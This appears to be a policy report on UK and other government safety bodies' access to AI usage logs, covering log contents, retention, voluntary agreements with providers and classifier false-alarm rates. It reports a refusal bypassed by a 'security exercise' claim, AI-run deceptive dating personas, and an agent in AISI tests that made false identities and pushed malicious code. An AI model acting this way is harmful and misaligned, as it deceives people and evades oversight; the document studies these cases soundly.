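# Government safety bodies and AI usage logs: what law and technology allow them to see

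## What AI usage logs are and which public bodies want to see them

A usage log is an AI company's record of a person's exchange with one of its systems. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the company that runs the service (the provider) stores the question and the answer, along with details of the account, the device and the time. Users see part of this record as their chat history. Providers use it to fix faults, train new models and catch people who break their rules.

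Much of the content in AI usage logs is private and unrelated to crime. Christakis (2026) compared five large chatbot services in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and described people confiding health symptoms, legal strategies and relationship crises to them. The logs also contain conversations in which people plan frauds or look for ways to break into other people's computers. Government bodies that study the dangers of AI would like to see these conversations, but most have no legal power to demand them.

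### What one record holds

Take an invented case. On a Tuesday afternoon a user asks a chatbot for an email that looks as if it came from the payroll office of a haulage firm, Marlow Freight, and that sends staff to a web page to "confirm" their bank details. This is phishing, the impersonation of a trusted sender in order to steal passwords or money. The chatbot refuses. The user explains that the email is for a staff security exercise, and the chatbot then searches the web for the name of the firm's head of payroll and writes it. The provider's record might look like this:

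| Field | Invented entry | Kind of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | The request for a payroll email, then the claim about a security exercise | Content |
| Outputs | A refusal, then the finished email | Content |
| Upload | A screenshot of a genuine Marlow Freight payslip notice | Content |
| Tool action | A web search for the head of payroll | Content |
| Memory | "Works in IT support", from a chat in March | Content |
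| Account | Name, email address, subscription | Account data |
| Time | 3 November, 14:07 to 14:19 | Account data |
| Connection | IP address, device, browser, rough location | Account data |
| Classifier score | Fraud, 0.91 out of 1 | Safety flag |
| Review status | In the queue for a human reviewer | Safety flag |

Content is what the user and the system said and did. Account data identifies the user and shows when and from where they used the service. Safety flags are marks the provider adds to a conversation. Most of them start with a classifier, an automated model that scores a conversation for a type of content such as fraud or planned violence.

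These fields broadly follow Christakis's inventory. The list in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) is longer, because Gemini can also carry out tasks on a user's phone and in a browser. It includes the steps the model took, screen captures, cookies that contain website login information, contacts, and call and message logs. Logs from this kind of assistant can therefore cover people who have never used it, such as those in the user's address book.

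The score of 0.91 in the example does little to show whether the request was criminal, because a fraudster and a genuine security trainer could type the same words and get the same email. The account data might tell them apart. An address at Marlow Freight's own domain would suggest a trainer, while an account opened that morning under a throwaway name would suggest a fraudster. The fields that best separate a crime from an innocent request are often the ones that identify the person, which is a large part of why access to logs is so hard to arrange.

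### How long providers keep logs

Retention periods depend on the provider, the product and the user's settings. The periods below come from the companies' own pages: OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for personal Claude accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for business customers, the Google notice, and a Microsoft help page. The API in the third row lets developers build Claude into their own software.

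| Service | Ordinary conversations | Main exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days. Longer for security or legal obligations |
| Claude, personal accounts | No fixed period; up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training. Flagged chats: up to 2 years |
| Claude API | 30 days | Flagged chats: up to 2 years. Other periods by agreement |
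| Gemini | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Temporary chats: 72 hours. Chats that human reviewers have read: up to 3 years |
| Microsoft Copilot, personal accounts | 18 months | None on the help page |

The Copilot figure may not apply to the new version of the app, which Microsoft released on 18 August 2026, because the privacy page for that version gives no retention period. Some business customers of other providers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their conversations after answering them. A court can also require a provider to keep conversations it would normally delete. OpenAI had to tell its users that an order in the New York Times's copyright suit overrode its normal deletion schedule.

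If the phishing user deletes the conversation the next morning, OpenAI would normally erase the text within 30 days. Anthropic does the same unless its classifier flagged the chat, in which case the company may keep the prompts and outputs for two years and the safety score for seven. When users delete their chats, the evidence that survives is therefore mostly what the provider's own filters flagged, and a researcher who arrives a year later has little chance of finding what the filters missed. Once the company has deleted the text of a flagged chat, nobody can check whether the remaining safety score was right.

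### Personal, de-identified and anonymous data

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The whole Marlow Freight record is personal data about the user, and parts of it are also personal data about the head of payroll, who never used the chatbot.

To de-identify the record, a provider strips out names, email addresses and other direct identifiers. The person may still be traceable, because the remaining text would mention a job in IT support and a particular haulage firm, and a colleague might recognise the person from those details alone. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but it still asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

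UK and EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, which is data that nobody could trace to a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. A national count of chats flagged for fraud in November would normally qualify, but a transcript with the names blacked out often would not.

### Safety bodies and their powers

A safety body is a government organisation that studies or tests the risks of AI. It researches what AI systems can do and how people might misuse them, and passes the results to ministers, companies and the public. Police forces investigate particular suspects and can ask a court for a warrant. Intelligence agencies collect information, often in secret, under their own powers. Regulators enforce rules and can penalise companies that break them. Legally, a safety body is usually more like a university laboratory than like any of these other organisations.

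The best-known example is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). The Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the federal industry department, describes its goal as advancing the science of AI safety, and the risks it covers include impersonation and fraud.

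AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. When the government changed the name, it also created a criminal misuse team to do joint research with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing, on subjects including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, 2025). AISI was then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham abolished that department on his first day as prime minister in July 2026 (Kattel, *The Moving Ministry*, 2026), and responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

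AISI has remained a research organisation inside a department, with no statutory power to demand models or data. Successive ministers defended that arrangement. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use and that existing regulators were best placed to do it. Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from April, that AISI's role was to build an evidence base to inform government decisions.

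Parliament has grown less comfortable with relying on voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, pointed out that AISI "is not a regulator" and that such cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents. The committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of mandatory incident reporting, but did not list access to usage logs. The debate over AISI's powers has mostly been about access to models before release, with much less attention to how people use them afterwards.

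The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, could give the government some new powers over AI companies. On 19 October 2026 ministers tabled an amendment that, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, would help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the clause, reads it as a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, which could extend to a foreign developer whose model an energy company uses. The government has described a narrower purpose. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published a week before the amendment, referred to protecting essential services such as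 hospitals and utilities. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons was still considering Lords amendments on 24 November. Inspection powers of this sort might reach some logs after a cyber incident, but they would fall well short of a right for AISI to study how the public uses chatbots.

### What AISI analyses, and why it would want more

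In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work on crime, which includes formal tests of how much a model helps a criminal, planned tests of consumer apps built on such models, and red teaming, in which experts play criminals and try to get help from a system. AISI also says it has built software to analyse "anonymised, open-source usage data" for patterns of misuse and ways people get round safeguards.

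On the natural reading, "open-source data" covers only data that anyone can obtain, such as the collections of chatbot conversations that researchers have published, and not private logs from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. What companies share with AISI under their voluntary agreements is a separate matter. Public collections are useful for developing and testing methods, but they are a doubtful guide to crime, because someone planning a fraud has little reason to choose a service that publishes its users' conversations.

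Tests and red teaming don't show how people actually use a model. In the Marlow Freight case, a tester could establish that the model writes a convincing payroll email and that the story about a security exercise gets past its refusal. The tester could not find out how many people had tried that story, whether they went on to ask for a fake login page, or whether criminals had switched to a trick that no expert had thought to simulate. AISI wants to identify the stages of a crime at which AI makes the most difference and to notice when a capability passes a turning point. Logs could show whether anyone has reached such a point, while test results alone can show only that it is possible.

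In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to the Commons in October, Narayan (2026) said that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and argued that government cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. This argument applies at least as strongly to misuse, because the provider holds the logs and chooses which cases to publish.

However, AISI's crime research draws on national security partners and on serious crime experts elsewhere in government. Their knowledge presumably makes the research better, but their involvement also gives users a fair reason to ask whether researchers who received a conversation would pass it on.

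### Five levels of access

"Access to usage logs" can mean anything from a meeting about company policy to a file with a suspect's name on it. Five levels cover the range, from the least revealing to the most:

1. Company procedures. The provider explains how its classifiers work, what score sends a chat to a human reviewer and when it would call the police. No user's data changes hands.
2. Published statistics. The provider reports, for example, how many accounts it closed for fraud in a quarter.
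3. Summaries of many conversations. The provider groups similar chats and describes each group: several hundred users asked for payroll emails and gave staff training as the reason.
4. De-identified transcripts. Researchers read the Marlow Freight conversation itself, without the name, email address or IP address.
5. Identified records. The recipient gets the whole record, account data included.

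Company procedures and published statistics seldom raise a data protection problem. Summaries can be anonymous if they cover large enough groups in general enough terms. Transcripts are often personal data even without names, and records that identify a person always are.

A safety body rarely needs to know who the user was. Summaries may be enough to spot a new kind of fraud, if the provider's method of grouping chats picks it up. To check whether a classifier is right about the chats it flags, or what it lets through, the body generally has to read transcripts. Records that identify users are mainly useful for acting against a particular person, which is police work.

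## What the logs can show about crime

AI companies already search their usage logs for crime, and much of what the public knows about criminal use of chatbots comes from the cases the companies choose to publish. Those cases can be detailed, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often people plan crimes with a chatbot.

### How a provider finds misuse

Suppose the invented user who wanted a payroll email from Marlow Freight really is a fraudster. Software examines the request before any person does. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists tools including classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known illegal files. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude, each checking for one type of harm during the conversation. If one detects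 a likely attempt to write spam or malware, the system can steer Claude's next answer with added instructions or, in a few cases, block it.

One request for a payroll email is weak evidence, so providers also look at what else the account has done. If the user had asked for the same email in the names of eleven other firms that week, the story about a security exercise would be hard to believe. For some risks, Anthropic summarises each interaction and searches an account's summaries for patterns that no single chat would reveal. Investigators also link accounts. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), they tied a new account to a banned network because both used the same proxies, intermediate servers that hide a user's location.

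Leads can come from outside too. Anthropic's staff watch hacker forums and messaging platforms, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* mentions reports from users.

A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange and the conversation around it. At OpenAI, the reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer study, or decide that the user has broken the rules. What reviewers see depends heavily on what the software flags. In child sexual abuse cases, for instance, OpenAI says its experts review conversations only after a classifier has flagged them. If the Marlow Freight email had scored 0.2 instead of 0.91, probably nobody at the company would have read it.

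When a reviewer confirms serious abuse, OpenAI may close the account and the person's other accounts, and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Investigators may also send technical details, such as the address of a fake login page, to other companies or the authorities. OpenAI decides separately whether to report a user to the police, and says it does so when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others.

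### Three cases

Anthropic's misuse report, published on 10 September 2026, covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (secretly training a rival model on Claude's answers). OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* from 8 October, is about Russian and Iranian propaganda, so the OpenAI case below is from July.

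Anthropic's fraud case concerns a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but Claude ran about three in four of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, about 2.36 million messages and at least 25,000 recipients. Users paid for in-app coins to keep talking. The studio hired real people for the live video calls that Claude couldn't make.

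The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic said that neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any single exchange. The studio's developer documents provided stronger evidence, describing a screen that became active only while an app store was reviewing the app. Anthropic presumably saw these documents because the studio also used Claude to build its software.

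Anthropic doesn't name the people behind the studio or estimate what users lost. It gave Apple and Google details of the apps and notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. Its account of this case doesn't mention any police force, although Anthropic says in the introduction that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".

Laboratory tests could easily miss a scheme like this. For example, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tests whether models give criminals useful information, and reports that 88.5% of answers scored low on how far someone could act on them. The dating studio had no need for such information, only for something that could hold thousands of friendly conversations at once.

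OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network, probably in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that OpenAI investigated after a tip from WhatsApp. The network used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to its targets. Its members posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers, and they created images of forged passports and legal notices.

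They also used ChatGPT to run the office, including to keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts. OpenAI took this as a sign that some of the people sending the messages might be trafficking victims, but it could not determine any individual's circumstances. Conversations also mentioned scam victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI had no evidence beyond the scammers' messages and could not confirm the losses. It shared what it calls relevant indicators with industry partners and "relevant authorities" that it did not name.

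In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study mutations that affect how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades the immune system. Research like this can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

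Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. They closed the associated accounts and shared their findings with government authorities and the affected AI companies, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic could show that the platform had evaded its regional restrictions, but not that anyone intended to make a weapon. Writing about similar research on toxins, the company concluded that it is impossible to reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields where the same knowledge can be used to treat people or to harm them.

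Account data can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic describes an attack by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing company data and demanding payment. They stole one victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account details attached to that key would have led to the victim. The account that investigators traced through its proxies belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Police would need evidence from outside the logs to establish who typed a message.

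### Why the reports are a poor guide to how common crime is

Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so the number of pages on each crime doesn't show how common it is. Based on the contents list, Anthropic gave 37 pages to cyber operations and four to scams and fraud, but it probably would not have written a case study about a thousand routine phishing emails.

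The number of banned accounts is no better a measure. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives a total of 11.4 million for January to June 2026, but that includes accounts closed for breaking commercial terms or for using Claude from an unsupported country. One operation can also hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had used 5,380 accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude.

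The biology chapter of the misuse report briefly offers a more useful kind of evidence. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search covered a fixed period and a defined group of users, it gives some idea of proportion. A safety body with access to logs could do the same for fraud, ideally with a random sample that included chats no classifier had flagged.

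Outsiders can check some of what the companies publish. In its report, Anthropic lists web domains and network addresses that other investigators can look up, and it notes that Microsoft had already described one of the hacking methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi. But outsiders can't see the conversations or the cases Anthropic left out. Anthropic also had commercial interests in the subject. It was planning a stock market listing when it published, as the broadcaster WDBO noted, and in part of the report it accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models. All this is a good reason to want an independent look at the logs, though it doesn't suggest that the cases are false.

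In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said that it increasingly found offenders using several AI models. The dating studio, for example, used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers and a third to make profile pictures, so each provider held only part of the evidence. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer leaves no log with any provider. If a company reports fewer fraud cases next year, the fraudsters may have moved to another service or to a model they run themselves.

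### Open collections of conversations

Researchers without access to company logs can use two large public collections of real conversations. The Allen Institute for AI built the first, WildChat, by offering free access to ChatGPT through the website Hugging Face to users who agreed to let it collect and publish their chats. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original version, which has a million conversations, with times, approximate locations and a coded version of each user's network address. The second, LMSYS-Chat-1M, is about the same size and covers 25 models, but has less information than WildChat about who said what and when. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes the sources of LMSYS-Chat-1M as a public demonstration of the Vicuna chatbot and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models.

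Anyone can repeat an analysis of these collections and check the result, which is a great advantage over company reports. The collections also contain the wording people used when they tried to get round a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found a wider variety of potentially toxic uses in WildChat than in the other collections they compared.

WildChat's users are an unusual group, though. The prospect of publication probably put off careful criminals, but WildChat required no login, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some people may have come to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. It also mentions people on low incomes and people in countries that ban ChatGPT as possible users. Because the users are anonymous, nobody can say whether WildChat contains more or less criminal planning than ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

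Filtering also distorts what the logs show. The largest public release of WildChat, which runs from April 2023 to July 2025, contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). Such a filter would probably remove a violent threat but not a polite request for a payroll email.

Researchers also have difficulty following one person through the data, because they have to treat each coded network address as a user, although a whole office can share an address and one person can have several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, where account logins and cookies identify users far more reliably. The repeated requests that would expose the Marlow Freight fraudster are therefore hard to find in WildChat.

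### Why most flags for a rare crime are wrong

Even with complete access to a provider's logs, a safety body could find that false alarms far outnumber real planned crimes. In an invented example, a provider handles 100 million conversations, and one in a million, or 100 in total, is about a real planned crime. A classifier that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 99 real cases and about 100,000 other conversations.

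The classifier finds 99 of the 100 real plans, but it also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,900 innocent conversations, or about 100,000. Only 99 of the roughly 100,100 flags are right, or about one in 1,000. The share is this small, despite the classifier's low error rate, because innocent conversations outnumber real plans by about a million to one.

Further checks can raise the share of flagged conversations that contain real plans. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a provider looks at each flagged user's account history and connections, and that this step keeps 90% of the real plans and 1% of the false alarms. Human reviewers then read what remains, confirming 90% of the real plans and wrongly confirming 2% of the innocent conversations.

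| Stage | Real plans left | Innocent conversations left | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the classifier | 99 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After account checks | About 89 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| After human review | About 80 | About 20 | About 4 in 5 |

At five minutes each, reviewers would need more than 8,000 hours to read every conversation the classifier flagged, but only about 90 hours to read those left after the account checks. They would still read about 1,000 innocent people's conversations and wrongly confirm 20 of them as real plans. The process would also miss about 20 of the 100 real plans, nearly all of which the classifier would flag but later steps would discard.

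The result depends on how common the crime is. If one conversation in 10,000 involved fraud, one in 11 of the same classifier's flags would be correct before further checks. The result also depends on whether later checks repeat the classifier's mistakes. A novelist who has spent six months on a murder plot will have a long history of alarming conversations, so checking the account could make the false alarm look more convincing.

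Fraud is hard to identify in the logs because victims and fraudsters put the same text into a chatbot. OpenAI has estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. An employee of Marlow Freight who pasted in the payroll email and asked whether it was genuine could easily trigger a fraud classifier.

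Anthropic ran into false alarms with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. Anthropic reported that in a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. On real traffic, it flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

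A test of that size was unlikely to reveal a small error rate. If 300 of the prompts were harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would have about a three in four chance of flagging none of them. Anthropic and the agency used artificial prompts because the company had to protect its users' data and the agency had to protect classified information. This let a government body help build a detector without reading anyone's chats, but Anthropic discovered the false alarms only when it ran the detector on real conversations.

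## What voluntary agreements with AI companies provide

The British, American and Australian governments have made voluntary agreements with AI companies. These mostly concern access to models, and some also cover statistics about how people use them. No company agrees in the published texts or announcements to give a safety body its users' conversations.

Many of the agreements are memoranda of understanding, which set out what two parties intend to do but usually do not legally require them to do it.

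| Agreement | Models and safeguards | Data on use | Legal force | Public record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Joint research on capabilities and security risks | Anthropic's Economic Index | Not binding | Full text |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Joint work on risks, possibly on safeguards | None mentioned | Not binding | Full text |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority access to models | Information on "real-world impacts" | Not binding | Full text |
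| AISI and Google DeepMind (research), December 2025 | Access to models for joint research | "Data", of an unstated kind | Not stated | Announcements |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges | Economic Index | Not binding | Full text |
| AISI and Microsoft, May 2026 | Tests of models and safeguards | None mentioned | Not stated | Announcements |
| US CAISI and five companies, as of May 2026 | Tests before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | None mentioned | Not stated | Announcements |

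### The British and American terms

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI then belonged to, signed the three British memoranda. The most detailed is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). In it, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, agrees to give AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models and to exchange technical information about what the models can do and how they affect the world, including emerging security risks. Such information would include a warning that fraudsters had begun using Gemini to write payroll emails, which Google DeepMind could send without sharing any chats.

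The two sides also agreed not to process personal data between them without a separate data sharing agreement. Sharing the Marlow Freight transcript would probably require one even with the names removed. The memorandum lasts 36 months.

AISI and Google DeepMind announced a second memorandum, on research, on the same day. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in the company's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, that it would share access to its "proprietary models, data and ideas". AISI's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, has similar wording, and neither specifies the data. The planned research includes the social and emotional effects of AI, which researchers could study using real conversations, volunteers or simulated users. The word "data" is therefore weak evidence that AISI can see logs.

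OpenAI committed to less. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, but does not specify what information. OpenAI described the memorandum's contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) does mention usage data. The parties plan to use Anthropic's Economic Index, its research on how people use Claude, to understand AI's place in the economy, a purpose unrelated to detecting crime. Figures on how much accountants use Claude, for example, would not reveal a payroll fraud.

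The American agreements also centre on model testing. US CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI on 5 May 2026. US CAISI had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described both partnerships as ongoing.

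The American agreements allow "post-deployment assessment". This probably means further tests of a model after release rather than a study of how the public uses it, because the announcement is about evaluating models. Staff from across government can take part in the evaluations, some of them in classified settings. If the agreements ever covered users' conversations, users would want to know which of those staff could read them.

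### What Australia gets from Anthropic

Anthropic described its agreement with the Australian government in firmer terms than the agreement itself uses. Anthropic (2026) said in *Australian government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety and research* that it "will share" Economic Index data with the government, starting with natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. The memorandum published by the Australian Government (2026) refers only to "drawing on" the Index to examine productivity and other economic and social effects. The memorandum has no clause on transcripts, and the parties state that they do not intend it to have legal effect.

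Anthropic already publishes findings from the Index, for example that Australians use Claude for a broader range of tasks than people in most countries. Neither document makes clear whether the government will receive anything more detailed. Anthropic also said it would share findings about risks and join safety evaluations with Australia's AI Safety Institute. The institute was still being set up in May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

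More detailed terms may exist or may follow. In March and April the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) prepared ministers to meet Anthropic's chief executive, and later released some of the papers under freedom of information law. In its briefing, the department compared the memorandum to a "head agreement", under which departments might negotiate further collaborations, including on AI safety. An official also mentioned a confidentiality deed in the subject line of an email of 13 March. The department blacked out much of the file, so the public can't tell what the deed was meant to protect. It may have covered only the negotiations or the company's investment plans.

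### The closest thing to live data

Government testers see things that ordinary customers don't. NIST said that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI in the US. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that AISI also switched off providers' classifiers for cyber attacks and gave AI agents internet access in tests from 25 to 28 July 2026. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created false online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade a volunteer on a real software project to accept malicious code.

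The records of such tests contain much of what a usage log does, including instructions, outputs and tool actions. But AISI wrote the instructions, so the records don't show what Anthropic's customers ask for.

The same limit would apply if a provider let testers watch its classifier score their prompts live. Testers could learn which wording lowers the score of the Marlow Freight email, and the provider could then fix the classifier, but testers would still see only their own prompts.

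AISI's agreement with Microsoft deals a little more directly with ordinary users. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists research on how chatbots interact with "users in sensitive contexts" alongside work on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but doesn't explain where the conversations for this research would come from. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* also refers to shared "datasets", but these are for developing tests with US CAISI, and it doesn't mention user logs.

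### A proposal to collect data after release

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that testing a model before release cannot fully predict its effects. It suggests extending the existing British and American testing agreements to cover data from after release. Governments would link three kinds of information: where companies build AI into their products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. For example, a government could learn more from a rise in reported payroll fraud if it could also see that requests to AI models for payroll emails had risen.

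The proposal distinguishes between model hosts, whose servers run a model, and application developers, who build the product that people use. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. When another company builds an app on OpenAI's model, that company receives the usage data. The host processes the data too, but customers often expect it to keep the data private. A government would therefore need to ask hosts and developers for different data. The table lists some of the proposed data points.

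| Data point | Who would supply it | Comparison with another field | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of users and volume of use | Model hosts | EU rules for online platforms with more than 45 million users | Coarse; a survey may be enough |
| Use by industry | Model hosts | US Census Bureau surveys of businesses | May reveal commercial opportunities |
| Purpose of requests, such as screening CVs | Application developers | US monitoring of how patients use medicines | May reveal commercial opportunities |
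| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Application developers | Payment data sent to the UK's Office for National Statistics | Privacy; people who know they are sharing aren't typical |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Companies running the services | EU reporting on content moderation | May reward companies for detecting less |

The comparison between chat logs and payment data is not very convincing. A statistics office can learn a lot from last week's total restaurant spending without seeing who ate there, but the useful details of a conversation often identify people. Asking for consent would ease the privacy problem but, as with WildChat, would probably put off careful criminals.

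Statistics on refusals and closed accounts would be easier to share and more useful for studying crime, but they have the serious drawback listed in the table. If ministers treated a high number of banned fraudsters as a sign of a dangerous product, a company could improve its figures by searching less hard for fraud. Stein and colleagues also warned that detailed information about misuse could help attackers.

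The agreements that governments have published since 2024 cover only a small part of this list. The Economic Index clauses come closest, as they resemble the request for use by industry.

### How Washington interrupted AISI's access

On 8 July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Two months later Anthropic left AISI out of the early testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with any of its models, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 9 September 2026). *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave no explanation and did not link the decision to AISI's July findings.

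A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises both accounts. A senior US official told Politico that Washington made the request "because they're American companies" and wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the affected models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

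The US government had already intervened in June, when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request about AISI. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI was working with new OpenAI models again by 1 December, when it published cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so it had more access than an ordinary customer. The summary of AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) doesn't state whether AISI received the models before their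 release.

Neither company broke its memorandum with Britain, because neither memorandum was binding. Nothing in those texts would prevent a similar request next year.

An interruption like this would harm a study of usage logs more than it would a model test, because AISI can test a model a month late. About a month passed between the first reports about Mythos 5.1 and the news of the reversal, long enough for OpenAI and Anthropic to erase chats that users had deleted. If AISI had depended on a regular sample of conversations, some of the evidence from September would have been gone by the time access resumed.

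### Voluntary terms or a legal power

Voluntary terms are quick to agree and easy to change. NIST said US CAISI's agreements were drafted to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. A law would need more precise definitions. For instance, eWEEK pointed out that Parliament would have to decide whether compulsory tests covered only the model or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access.

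A company that cooperates voluntarily may also give a safety body more help than one acting under a legal order, which has less reason to offer anything the order doesn't mention. A company that trusts the body may remove safeguards for it, explain odd results and suggest better tests. Google DeepMind began by letting AISI test its models in 2023 and expanded the partnership into joint research two years later.

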